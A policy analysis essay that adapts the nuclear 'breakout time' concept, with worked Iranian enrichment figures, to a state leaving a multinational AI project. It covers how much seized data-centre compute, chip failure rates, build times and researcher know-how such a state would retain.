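# Breakout time for a state that leaves a joint AI project

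## What does breakout time mean for a member of a joint AI project?

For a member of a joint AI project, breakout time is the time from its decision to leave until it has a competitive AI programme of its own. The term comes from nuclear policy, where it means the time a state would need, after deciding to do so, to produce enough weapons-grade material for one nuclear bomb. Officials and analysts have applied it mainly to Iran. Several researchers have proposed that a group of states build the most advanced AI systems together, with shared data centres, staff and results. A member might later quit such a project and keep the data centres on its own soil, the people it had sent, and perhaps a copy of the AI models.

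Nobody has built such a project yet, so any estimate has to rest on models, the records of AI companies, or older joint programmes in other fields. The nuclear measure of breakout time is a good place to start, because people have argued for more than a decade about what it leaves out, and many of their arguments also apply to AI.

### The nuclear measure

Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Reactor fuel typically contains less than 5 percent and a weapon about 90 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). To raise the share, engineers turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spin it in centrifuges, which separate the lighter uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238. One centrifuge raises the share only slightly, so plants connect many in cascades.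 Each cascade produces an enriched stream and a waste stream called tails, which typically still contains 0.3 to 0.4 percent uranium-235, according to the Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout*.

Engineers count the effort in separative work units, or SWU. The number of units depends on how much product the plant makes, how rich that product is, how rich the starting material was, and how much uranium-235 the operators leave behind in the tails. For P kilograms of product and T kilograms of tails from F kilograms of feed, with uranium-235 shares of p, t and f, the formula is:

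SWU = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1)·ln(x / (1 − x))

Most of the work of enriching uranium comes at the beginning. Making one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 percent takes more than 200 kilograms of natural uranium, and the plant has to pass all of it, as gas, through the early stages. By the time the uranium has reached 20 percent, about 90 percent of the work is done, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). A state that already owns enriched uranium therefore has a long head start.

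The calculation also needs an end point. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, uses a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded" (quoted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*). For highly enriched uranium, this is 25 kg of uranium-235, or about 28 kg of metal at 90 percent enrichment, including an allowance for manufacturing losses. The figure is a convention, and other analysts use different amounts. Iran Watch, a website that follows Iran's weapons programmes, assumes a finished core of 16 kg and mentions experts who think 7 kg would be enough for a weaker bomb.

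### The one-year target of 2015

In 2015 Iran and six powers reached a nuclear agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. The American negotiators had instructions to raise Iran's breakout time to one year and keep it there for a decade or more, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). They did this by limiting Iran to enriching with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1, and to holding 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to no more than 3.67 percent.

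Published figures roughly reproduce the result. The Washington Institute estimates that making one significant quantity from natural uranium takes about 5,000 SWU. According to Iran Watch, an IR-1 has delivered about 0.8 SWU a year in practice, so 5,060 of them deliver about 4,050 SWU a year. At that rate, Iran would have needed almost fifteen months starting from natural uranium alone.

The permitted stockpile shortens the breakout time. Three hundred kilograms of the gas contain about 200 kg of uranium, which contains a little over 7 kg of uranium-235. This is well short of 25 kg, but the slow early stages of enrichment are already done. By the formula above, feeding the stockpile in first saves between 800 and 950 SWU, depending on the tails. That leaves a little more than 4,000 SWU, which the permitted machines supply in about twelve months.

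Estimates of breakout time are sensitive to their inputs. The Washington Institute puts the IR-1 centrifuge's output at 0.75 to 1 SWU a year, and the same calculation gives thirteen months at the low end of that range and ten at the high end. Different combinations of limits can also give the same breakout time. Defense One points out that negotiators could have allowed a larger stock and fewer centrifuges without changing it.

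What a state might bring back into use matters more still. The Institute for Science and International Security's *The Nuclear Deal in Charts, Assuming a Revived Nuclear Deal* puts breakout time in 2016 to 2019 at eight months, not twelve. Its analysts assumed that Iran would reinstall about 1,000 more powerful centrifuges, the IR-2m, which it had dismantled and put into storage under the deal. The US government assumed that Iran would not. At roughly 4 SWU each, those thousand machines would have about doubled Iran's capacity. The two estimates differ by four months because of a judgement about conduct, and no measurement taken in 2015 could have settled it. (Iran did later redeploy the machines fairly quickly, which supports the institute's assumption.)

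### What the estimates have counted

The agreement broke down after President Trump announced the American withdrawal in May 2018. From July 2019 the IAEA found that Iran was exceeding one limit after another, and estimates of its breakout time fell. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. The estimates below do not all measure the same thing.

| When | Estimate | What it covers | Reported by |
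|---|---|---|---|
| Before the interim deal of 2013 | 2–3 months | Material for one bomb | Arms Control Association |
| While the limits of 2015 held | At least 12 months | Material for one bomb | Congressional Research Service |
| June 2020 | 3–6 months | Material for one bomb | Arms Control Association |
| March 2022 | As little as one week | Material for one bomb | Congressional Research Service, from a State Department official |
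| May 2025 | Probably less than one week | Material for one bomb | Congressional Research Service, from the Defense Intelligence Agency |

The newest American estimate is nine months to a year, according to anonymous sources cited in The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear programme, sources say*, published about two months into the war that began in February 2026. This estimate covers both producing the material and building a bomb. The comparable estimate just before the June 2025 strikes was three to six months. "Less than a week" was also correct for Iran in the spring of 2025, because it covers only the material.

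The latest figure is very uncertain. The Arms Control Association's *Did Iran's Nuclear and Missile Programs Pose an Imminent Threat?* (2026) concludes that the two main plants, at Natanz and Fordow, are probably inoperable. But about 440 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent apparently survived the bombing, and inspectors have been unable to check it since.

According to the Congressional Research Service, State Department officials thought that if Iran had gone back to all the 2015 limits, its breakout time would have grown again, but to less than a year, because Iranian engineers had by then learned to run better centrifuges. This matters a good deal for AI because an agreement could put the machines back into storage but could not remove the engineers' experience.

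### Criticisms of the measure

The usual complaint about breakout time is that it stops too early. A state with enough enriched gas must still convert it to powder and then to metal, machine a core, assemble the other components and fit the weapon to a missile. When the deal was concluded, US intelligence thought Iran would need about a year for the steps other than producing the material. It also thought Iran could do both jobs at once, so the total was still about a year. Because the slower job determines the total time, a fall in breakout time from a year to a week brought the bomb closer by much less than 51 weeks. A leaked Israeli assessment from June 2020, which the Arms Control Association cites, estimated six months for the material and about two years for the bomb.

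Secret sites are the more serious gap in the one-year estimate, which assumed that Iran would use its declared, inspected plants. The US government long thought a covert plant more likely, so the Congressional Research Service states that breakout time does not accurately measure Iran's weapons capability. Before the deal was complete, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) reported little sign that Washington was demanding inspections tough enough to rule out a hidden stock of centrifuges. Some analysts call the covert route "sneak-out", which the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* distinguishes from open breakout.

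A covert route is usually slower, since the state has to hide the plant and keep it small. How much slower depends on the uranium the state starts with. Iran Watch modelled a secret plant of 3,132 centrifuges making material for five bombs. It would take 496 days from natural uranium, 153 days from 5 percent uranium, and 15 days from the 60 percent stock. On the same figures, starting with a 60 percent stock leaves under 3 percent of the total enrichment work to do. These times exclude building the plant.

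The Arms Control Association also objects that a single untested bomb has little military value, so a state serious about acquiring nuclear weapons would want several, which would take longer and make discovery more likely. It adds that breakout time measures capacity, not intent. Between 2019 and 2020, Iran's breakout time fell sharply even though, as far as American agencies could tell, its leaders had not decided to build a weapon.

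A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service in 2021 that breakout time was a useful metric for setting negotiating goals and had helped in "explaining the deal and selling it politically". Jon Wolfsthal, who had served on President Obama's National Security Council, gave a better reason for using it, which was that the one-year breakout time was meant to give other states time to respond. On this view, breakout time matters because it sets an upper limit on the response window, the period in which the others can still act before the breakout succeeds. This purpose applies to AI with little change.

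### Two designs for a joint AI project

What a departing member could take with it depends on how the project is organised, and the two most detailed proposals differ in almost every respect.

The philosopher William MacAskill describes his proposed joint project in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI. He defines AGI, artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. He calls the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the intergovernmental body that ran the first global system of communications satellites, and warns that many of the specifics are probably wrong.

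The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of advanced chips. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. Other states and large companies could buy in. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries.

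Votes are based on equity. The United States would hold 52 percent, the other eight founders would share 15 percent, and countries that respect the project's rules without joining would share 10 percent. The remaining 23 percent would be sold, but companies that bought some would get no vote. Most matters need only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. These include releasing the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and enforcing the agreement, so the remaining members could not punish a departing one without meeting both requirements.

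Under MacAskill's proposal, members would also need the project's approval to train any model with more than 10^27 FLOP (arithmetic operations) outside it, and would have to accept oversight to make sure that such a model could not meaningfully automate AI research. A member that followed these rules would have no frontier programme (one that builds the most capable AI systems of the time) on the day it left.

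The second proposal leaves out the United States and China. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) addresses what it calls AI bridge powers, countries that have their own strong researchers, data and computing but are too small to keep up with the frontier alone. Its 29 authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and several members of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The paper does not list the member states, though most of its examples of available computing power are European. The leading staff would work together at a few core facilities, fewer than the number of members, while computing could be spread more widely.

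The Oxford blueprint deliberately leaves the question of votes open. Abecassis and colleagues want member states to supervise the project and an appointed leadership to run it with broad discretion, and they leave the rest to the founders. They also do not settle whether members would license the finished models or whether a central body would run them and give members access. That choice matters greatly for a later exit, because a member that runs the models itself has a copy of the weights, or at least the machines that store one.

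*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a short companion piece on the OECD's AI policy site, leans towards giving members their own copies of the models. Countries would share the cost of training and then run the models independently for their own citizens and industries. It also praises a French–British scheme in which national computing centres contribute to joint training and keep complete control of their own machines. Because governments give up less under both arrangements, the project would be easier to join, but breakout time would be shorter. MacAskill instead proposes remote shut-off for the data centres and splitting the weights among the founders.

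### Where the clock starts and stops

Breakout time, as defined at the outset, runs from a member's decision to leave until it has a competitive programme. Both the start and end points need more precise definitions before anyone can estimate the length in months.

Breakout time can be measured from a member's secret decision to leave or from its announced exit. A government may keep its decision secret for a long time while it orders chips, lists the researchers it wants back, and assigns its own nationals to the parts of the project it knows least about. Suppose, for illustration, that a member needs eighteen months in total and keeps its decision secret for the first ten. Its breakout time is eighteen months from the decision and eight from the announcement. Planners in the departing state can use the eighteen-month figure to judge how hard the job is, but the remaining members have only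 eight months' warning unless they find out earlier. If the agreement sets a notice period, a delay between announcing a withdrawal and its taking effect, it still makes sense to count from the announcement, since a state can prepare at full speed during that period.

A member of a joint AI project could break out openly or covertly. In an open exit it declares its withdrawal, as North Korea did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and everyone then knows what it is trying to do. In a covert programme it remains a member in good standing while secretly building a rival effort. The nuclear comparison suggests that the covert route takes longer, and there is reason to expect the same for AI because a data centre large enough to train a frontier model is hard to conceal. But unlike a state secretly enriching uranium, a covert builder in a joint project keeps receiving the project's results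 until someone notices. Iran Watch treats the risk of detection as a matter of how conspicuous the work is and how long it takes, and both would also matter in the secret stage of an AI breakout. A member could delay the conspicuous part, the large training run, until after it had announced its exit.

There are at least three places to stop the clock.

The easiest target is to match the best model the project had on the day the member left. Because this target is fixed, it is the closest equivalent to the significant quantity in nuclear breakout estimates. A member that leaves with the weights and enough chips to run them has already reached it, so its breakout time by this measure is close to zero. That is little evidence of whether it could ever produce the next model.

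A harder test is whether the state can stay within a stated lag of the moving frontier, say six months. This fits the word "competitive" best. The lag has to be shorter than the gap between the best closed models and the best freely downloadable ones. Otherwise any country with enough chips could pass the test by downloading a model, whether or not it had ever been in a joint project. Abecassis and colleagues, writing in November 2025, put that gap at more than six months in one passage and at only three months, for certain capabilities, in another.

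The most demanding endpoint for breakout time is a programme whose AI systems can carry out AI research themselves. MacAskill's limits on outside training are aimed at this capability. Abecassis and colleagues expect that once the leading systems equal or surpass the best human researchers, the gap between leaders and followers will probably widen. If they are right, the months before that point matter far more than the months after it, and a departing member that arrives half a year late may never catch up. Automated research could instead help a follower with few staff more than a leader with many. Nobody has evidence from a state programme either way.

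Estimates of breakout time for the same country on the same day can differ widely depending on which of these endpoints they use, as the Iranian estimates of spring 2025 did. A claim that a member "could break out in a year" is meaningful only if the speaker specifies when the year starts and what the member would achieve by the end of it.

### Where the comparison fails

Breakout from a joint AI project resembles nuclear breakout in some ways, though the differences are just as important. Data centres are like centrifuges because they determine how much work a state can do in a month. Model weights and know-how are like enriched uranium because they represent work already done. The calculation for Iran showed how much of the total work a good starting stock can save, and a member that leaves with weights would probably save work in the same way.

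A state that leaves a joint AI project has no fixed quantity to reach. The 25 kg used in nuclear breakout estimates is a convention, but physics determines the separative work it requires, and that work was the same for an IR-1 centrifuge in 2015 as in 2025. The computing needed for a given AI capability keeps falling as researchers find better methods. Abecassis and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which came near frontier performance for less money. An estimate of how much work a departing member has left therefore goes out of date even if the member does nothing.

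Weights, unlike uranium, can also be copied. Under nuclear safeguards, a state declares its whole inventory and inspectors measure it, so a missing kilogram shows up as a shortfall. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the remaining members could audit every data centre after an exit, find nothing missing, and still not know whether the departing state had a second set. A single set of weights can run on as many chips as its holder can find, whereas enriched uranium is used up in one bomb. In this respect, weights are more like the knowledge Iranian engineers gained about centrifuges, which a return to the old limits could not undo.

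Finally, a state with enough uranium for one bomb still has enough a year later, whatever its rivals do, but a state whose AI model matches the frontier today will be behind a year later unless it trains another. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of the largest training run will multiply by about 2.4 each year, from roughly $500 million in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, though they caution that the method behind these figures is unreliable. A departing member would therefore have to keep spending after it reached the frontier, and it may be unable to afford to stay there.

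This last difference makes breakout harder for the member than the nuclear analogy suggests, while copyable weights make it easier. A member could reach exit-day performance far faster than any nuclear breakout, but building a programme that keeps up could take much longer or never succeed.

### An example project

A hypothetical example with round numbers makes the estimates that follow easier to compare. A joint project has computing power equal to 1,000,000 Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre chip that performs about 10^15 operations a second. Such totals are usually given in H100-equivalents, since newer chips do the work of several H100s. One member hosts 100,000 H100-equivalents on its territory and decides to leave.

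These figures are plausible. Abecassis and colleagues count 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries combined, based on the clusters that the research organisation Epoch AI had on record in October 2025. The whole project would match the American total recorded that month, which has since grown. The departing member's share is about the size of one of the five "Gigafactories" that the European Union plans for 2027, each with more than 100,000 AI chips.

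Under MacAskill's scheme, the eight founders other than the United States would together host 500,000 H100-equivalents, an average of 62,500 each. The departing member, with a tenth of the project's computing power, is therefore a fairly large host. An equal split of the eight founders' 15 percent of the equity would give it less than 2 percent, so its vote would be small even though it had a good deal of hardware within reach. If the United States left instead, it would have half of the machines on its soil, and the question would be how long the remaining members needed to recover.

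The size of the share matters most for training. At full nominal speed, the whole project would perform the 10^27 operations of MacAskill's threshold in about twelve days, while the departing member's 100,000 H100-equivalents would take 116 days. Real training runs reach only part of the nominal speed, so both would take longer in practice.

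## How much of the computing power on its territory could a departing member keep using?

The 100,000 H100-equivalents in the example are on the departing member's territory, so its government could seize the buildings in a day. Using the chips effectively would be harder. A foreign company may hold the passwords, the chips may be spread across ten small sites when the state needs one large one, and nobody may be willing to sell it replacements. No government is known to have seized a large AI data centre, so the estimates below rely on the contracts for today's foreign-hosted sites and on failure records from companies that run large clusters.

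### Ownership and possession

American companies plan to put some of their largest AI sites abroad, especially in the Gulf. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares four of these deals. In the United Arab Emirates the local partner is G42, an AI company that the state effectively controls. In Saudi Arabia it is HUMAIN, which the sovereign wealth fund owns.

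| Deal | Who owns the site | Who runs the AI systems | Security agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42, Emirates | G42 | Microsoft | Contract between the two companies |
| Stargate UAE, Emirates | G42 | OpenAI, Oracle and other American firms (expected) | Only a general partnership between the two governments |
| Amazon–HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia | Not disclosed | Amazon runs the cloud, HUMAIN its own models | None disclosed |
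| Nvidia–HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia | HUMAIN | HUMAIN | None disclosed |

If Saudi Arabia broke with Washington, it would already be running the Nvidia–HUMAIN site, so little would change on the first day. At the Microsoft site in the Emirates, G42 holds the building, power supply and cooling, but Microsoft runs the cloud system on the machines. Microsoft has also considered a "vault within a vault" design that would seal off the advanced chips and model weights from the rest of the building. Even if the Emirates locked Microsoft out, it would have no easy way to get into the machines.

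A state can host far more chips than it owns. Under a preliminary agreement, the Emirates could reportedly import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, of which 100,000 would go to the Emirati firm G42 and 400,000 to American firms operating there. An estimate of a departing member's computing power therefore depends on whether it includes all the chips on the member's territory or only those the member owns. For the Emirati imports, the first count would be five times the second.

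Whoever controls a site decides who uses its machines, even if a contract gives someone else the better claim to them. Microsoft's agreement with G42 provides for financial penalties and arbitration in London. An arbitrator could award compensation but could not retrieve the machines. Most Gulf data centres are on land held under long-term use rights, and some areas bar outsiders from owning land, according to the law firm Covington's *Tips for US Investors Eyeing Middle East Data Centers* (2025). CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* describes Saudi and Emirati proposals for "digital embassies", in which a foreign government's own law would apply to the data it keeps in Saudi Arabia or the Emirates. That would strengthen the foreign government's legal case, but the servers would still be in the host country. Chavez concludes that, without clearer legal arrangements, the host's sovereignty over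 physical assets may ultimately override American influence.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, thinks that Gulf states could "try to seize control of the chips" in a dispute, according to Arab News' *Oil to algorithms*, but adds that Washington could limit chip licences in return. A host also has milder options. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, warns that a government may change the tax, energy or data rules once investors can no longer move the asset. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (August 2026) says that host governments may have legal powers to make operators disclose data or change how they operate, and that heavy reliance on foreign sites would give hosts leverage in a crisis.

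These milder powers may matter more than seizure, because a member can use them while it is still in good standing. It could require local staff in every control room or a domestic copy of the operating keys, and call either one a routine security rule. Chavez describes a related problem, which he calls drift. An operator with 100,000 licensed chips adds a few thousand more, then extra power and cooling, then another building, and no single step is large enough to trigger a new review. A member of a joint project could increase its hosted share in the same way before leaving.

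### What keeps a seized site running

Electricity is the input the host is best placed to secure. A site with 100,000 H100s draws roughly 140 megawatts, including servers and cooling, and a government that controls its own grid can guarantee that supply. Some sites instead use gas turbines, permanently or while they wait for a grid connection, and the turbines need fuel and maintenance.

The equipment between the grid and the chips is more fragile. Large transformers are custom-made, and buyers in North America now wait more than two years for one on average and sometimes five, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie study of where companies build data centres. Large gas turbines take two to three years or more. A state that lost a transformer on the day it left could therefore wait longer for a replacement than it had expected the whole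 breakout to take.

The departing state's computing site would be easy to disable. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East. The strikes interrupted power and set off fire-suppression systems, which caused further water damage. Brookings concludes that an attacker can take a large cluster offline by hitting only its cooling, transformers or generators, and that air defences and reinforced buildings are expensive and may not stop sustained swarms of cheap drones. The remaining members would probably not bomb a former partner, but a third country might, and the departing state would by then have lost whatever protection the project gave it. Brookings also lists digital sabotage, which would be easier to deny than bombing, among the risks to foreign sites.

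Software is a less obvious weakness. A cluster can keep running on the drivers and firmware it has on the day of the exit, but without updates it would gradually become less secure and less compatible with new training programs. If the operator's login system, encryption keys or licence checks run from another country, the machines could stop within hours. A remote shut-off built into the chips could also stop them.

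Skilled operators make a large difference to how reliably a cluster runs. The engineers who trained BlueLM, a Chinese language model, cut the daily hardware failure rate of a cluster of thousands of chips from 2 percent to 0.1 percent by tracking down recurring faults, according to the *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025). Meta's training runs suggest the same. Its OPT-175B run, on 992 older A100 chips, restarted more than 105 times, about once every 14 hours, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Its Llama 3 run used sixteen times as many chips and stopped about once every three hours. That is nearly four times as many chip-hours between stops, even though the H100s used for Llama 3 suffer memory errors about three times as often as A100s.

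A departing member that kept the machines but lost the people who ran them might return to the high failure rates seen early on. The number of people it lost would depend on who staffed the site. If the project had posted foreign engineers to each data centre, it could withdraw them within days.

### How fast a cluster shrinks without replacements

With a normal supply of parts, very few chips are out of use at any moment. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) puts the availability of H100 servers at 99.3 percent, so a site with 100,000 chips would have about 700 unavailable. The number of working chips falls only when broken parts are not repaired or replaced.

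Meta's Llama 3 training run provides the most useful public figures on chip failures. Over 54 days on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, including 148 from faulty chips and 72 from the memory attached to them, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions*. TrendForce, a market research firm, reports that these chip and memory faults amount to about 9 percent of chips a year. That figure probably overstates permanent losses, since a restart or a small repair can clear some faults.

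*ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM found hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month in its own clusters, and that many of the failures required the vendor to make the repair. By contrast, the software engineer Sean Goedecke repeats an anonymous claim that a university cluster lost less than 20 percent of its chips in six years. The table applies each rate to the example's 100,000 chips and assumes that the departing member cannot repair or replace anything.

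| Record | Left after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| University cluster, 20% in six years | 96,000 | 93,000 | 89,000 |
| Meta's Llama 3 run, 9% a year | 91,000 | 83,000 | 75,000 |
| IBM, 2% a month | 78,000 | 62,000 | 48,000 |
| IBM, 5% a month | 54,000 | 29,000 | 16,000 |

The last row is too pessimistic for a state with competent technicians, because many hardware failures are repairable faults in cables, power supplies and boards. A member that prepared well could plausibly still be using 75,000 to 90,000 chips after three years, and one that did not could plausibly be using about half.

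A standard H100 server holds eight chips, and large training jobs normally use whole servers. If 9 percent of chips fail at random in a year and nobody moves working chips between servers, only about 47 percent of servers will still have eight working chips. To keep most of the cluster useful, the state would need technicians to strip broken servers for parts and rebuild complete ones, and some of the rebuilt servers would not last. The BlueLM engineers found that machines with earlier faults were more likely to fail again even after repair, so they kept them out of large runs.

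Network parts fail as well. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that a job on 100,000 chips would hit its first broken link within half an hour, even if each link lasted five years on average. The failure rate measured at the Chinese company Alibaba was lower. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, 0.057 percent of the links between servers and switches there failed each month. With one link per chip, 100,000 chips would have 57 failures a month, or one every thirteen hours. Cables and optical parts also come from more manufacturers than AI chips do, so an embargo on them would be harder to enforce.

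None of these failures has to end a training run. Engineers regularly save the state of the run, which is called checkpointing, and restart from the last copy. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* concludes that this works even for clusters of more than a million chips. But the run needs spare machines to replace the broken ones. *AIReSim* (2026) is a simulator built to work out how many, but simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate without it. Meta's cluster worked at about 38 percent of its nominal speed, and at that rate the example's 116-day run would take about ten months. With 9 percent of chips failing each year, about 7,500 would fail in that time, so the state would have to set aside that many as spares from the start.

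Public arguments about how long AI chips last are mostly about how long they stay profitable. Before the AI boom, cloud companies assumed about six years, according to the South China Morning Post's *AI's US$400 billion problem*. Some critics now think two or three is realistic, according to Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem*, mainly because newer chips do far more work for the same electricity. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that an old chip becomes worthless to a cloud company once power and cooling cost more than customers will pay for its output. A state that cannot buy newer chips would run the old ones despite the cost. The evidence on physical durability is more encouraging for such a state. Amazon's cloud chief claimed in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server, a design first sold in 2020.

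Obsolescence still matters, because other countries' clusters keep growing. The computing used to train notable models doubles about every five and a half months, according to *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). At that rate, it would grow more than fourfold in a year, while the departing member would lose perhaps a tenth of its chips. Broken parts would be the larger problem only for a state that had also lost its technicians.

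### Which work the studies would keep at home

Computing sites do two broad kinds of work, training and inference. Training creates a model and needs a very large number of chips working together for months. Inference runs the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks, and operators can spread it over many smaller sites.

Egan would set the strictest limits, keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies and letting American companies supply less advanced computing to everyone else. If American power shortages forced some frontier training abroad, she would trust only Australia and the United Kingdom with it. She cites as a precedent Pine Gap, a secret facility in the Australian desert that the United States and Australia set up by treaty in 1966 and still staff together. She worries less about a host seizing a site than about a partner such as the Emirates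 building so much capacity that it no longer needs the United States.

Chavez would base access more on the country than on the workload. Close allies with strong legal systems would get advanced chips by default. Where a country's courts could not support outside oversight, he would insist on direct contractual control, continuous monitoring and little exposure to frontier capabilities, and would refuse access if that was not enough. Brookings asks which workloads belong in which countries but leaves the answer to papers due over the following nine months. It notes that inference works better close to users, while training can happen almost anywhere. A project that moved all its training to one country would therefore lose little performance, though it would need enough electricity there.

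Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to share the buildout of data centres. They argue that a host government can tax, inspect and regulate the data centres on its soil, and that it could do real harm by credibly threatening to take even a few percent of the world's computing power offline. They also stress that this power is limited, because the host does not automatically control the models trained there and still depends on foreign suppliers for the hardware.

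If a joint project followed Egan's rule, all frontier training would take place in three of MacAskill's nine founding countries. Germany or South Korea would host only inference and could keep far less computing power if they left, but they would also have much less reason to join.

### Chips that can train and chips that cannot

An H100-equivalent measures only arithmetic speed, so the example's total of 100,000 could describe very different collections of machines. Chips in a large training run constantly exchange results, so they need a very fast network between them. One campus with 100,000 connected chips can train a large model, but ten sites with 10,000 chips each would have to run separate, smaller jobs unless the state built fast links between them and had engineers who could make training work across the distance.

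Some sites cannot train models at all. The American company Groq and the oil company Saudi Aramco, for example, built a large cluster in Saudi Arabia purely for inference. Such machines would count toward a member's total computing power. After leaving, the member could use them to run models for its own companies and ministries, but they would not help it make the next model.

A state could try to gather its scattered chips in one place. Brookings notes that standalone chips such as the H100 are portable enough to smuggle, whereas Cerebras's WSE-3 is much harder to steal. The newest Nvidia racks, which wire 72 chips together and rely on liquid cooling, are also awkward to move. Even with H100s, the state would have to build a site with enough power, cooling and networking for all of them, unless it had already prepared one.

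The size a data centre needs to be useful for training also keeps rising. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe a 100-megawatt data centre as large but no longer big enough for frontier training. The departing member's entire hosted share would be about 140 megawatts, which is not much more.

### Replacing what is lost

The fastest build of a frontier data centre took about four months, and the fastest planned build of a gigawatt-scale site is due to take twelve, according to Epoch AI figures cited in Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). The companies behind these builds could buy almost anything they needed.

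Typical times are much longer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated in June 2026 how long a 100-megawatt site takes from final approval to its first running chips:

| Country | Months to first operation |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

These figures exclude the early search for land and permits, and reaching full capacity takes roughly another year. A new German site would therefore need about four and a half years. Build times vary widely between projects. OpenAI switched on the first 147 megawatts of its site in Abilene, Texas, in 13 months, while the American company Colt took six years to open a 100-megawatt site in Mumbai after buying the land. The estimate for the Emirates also does not account for the 2026 war, which adds a further year's delay in the study's less optimistic scenario.

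A government could build faster than usual for its country by overriding planning rules and putting its own project first in the queue for a grid connection. The Emirates build quickly largely because officials can tell state-owned utilities to give projects this priority. But such orders wouldn't supply transformers or turbines, which a country of ordinary size mostly imports.

It would also need chips, and might get none if it were sanctioned. According to Egan, Nvidia holds about 90 percent of the market for data-centre AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips for American firms. China is the obvious alternative supplier, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect it to make only 1 to 2 percent as much AI computing power as the United States in 2026. Even favoured buyers can face delays. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*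 reports that after President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, older rules still required government approval for exports, and the promised chips did not arrive.

Bank of America estimates that chips and other computing equipment make up about 80 percent of the cost of a new AI data centre. The departing member could build the rest by itself, but slowly, so for the first few years most of its computing power would come from the chips it held when it left.

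### Three cases for the example

The cases below count only chips that the departing member could use together in a large training run.

About 95,000 of the 100,000 stay usable at first if the machines are on one campus that a national company owns and runs, the state has its own operators and spare parts, and no one abroad holds the keys. At Meta's failure rate, about 86,000 would still be usable a year later. The Nvidia–HUMAIN arrangement and the French–British scheme of nationally controlled computing centres both come close to these conditions.

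In a mixed arrangement, the number of chips usable for a training run falls to about 50,000 out of 100,000. Suppose one campus holds 60,000 chips and smaller sites that run finished models hold the other 40,000. The project withdraws its engineers and the vendor stops making repairs. If the campus then loses 2 percent of its chips a month, IBM's lower figure, it has about 50,000 left after nine months. The smaller sites keep working and may be valuable, but they do not add to the training run. A state could also be left with half of the chips if it owned half of the machines and a foreign operator locked the others before leaving.

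The state could use almost none of the chips, perhaps 5,000 in universities and government laboratories, if a remote shut-off works, a foreign operator wipes the control software as it leaves, or an attack destroys the transformers and cooling. MacAskill's plan for remote shut-off aims for this result. The state would still have the buildings and possibly the chips, so it could use more of them if its engineers found a way to restart them.

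A member that prepares in secret could keep using more of its chips after it leaves. It can buy transformers and spare servers, train local operators, and move work so that the best-connected campus ends up on its territory. Each of these steps has an innocent explanation, and a year of them could raise the share of chips it can keep using from half to nearly all. Spare parts and trained operators would help very little, though, against a working shut-off.

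## What would its researchers, methods and model weights be worth outside the project?

Besides the chips on its territory, a departing member would have citizens who had worked in the project and knew how it trains its models, and it might hold a copy of the models. Each of these can make up for a shortage of other resources. Better methods reduce the computing a training run needs, for example, and a good model can do some of the work of engineers the state lacks.

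### Skill that nobody has written down

Much of what a frontier team knows is not in its papers or code. It is tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing the work and cannot fully write down as instructions. The engineers who reduced BlueLM's failure rate had it, and so did the Iranians who learned to run better centrifuges. In AI research, it includes judging which of many plausible experiments should get the chips, noticing early that a large run is going wrong, and remembering which ideas failed.

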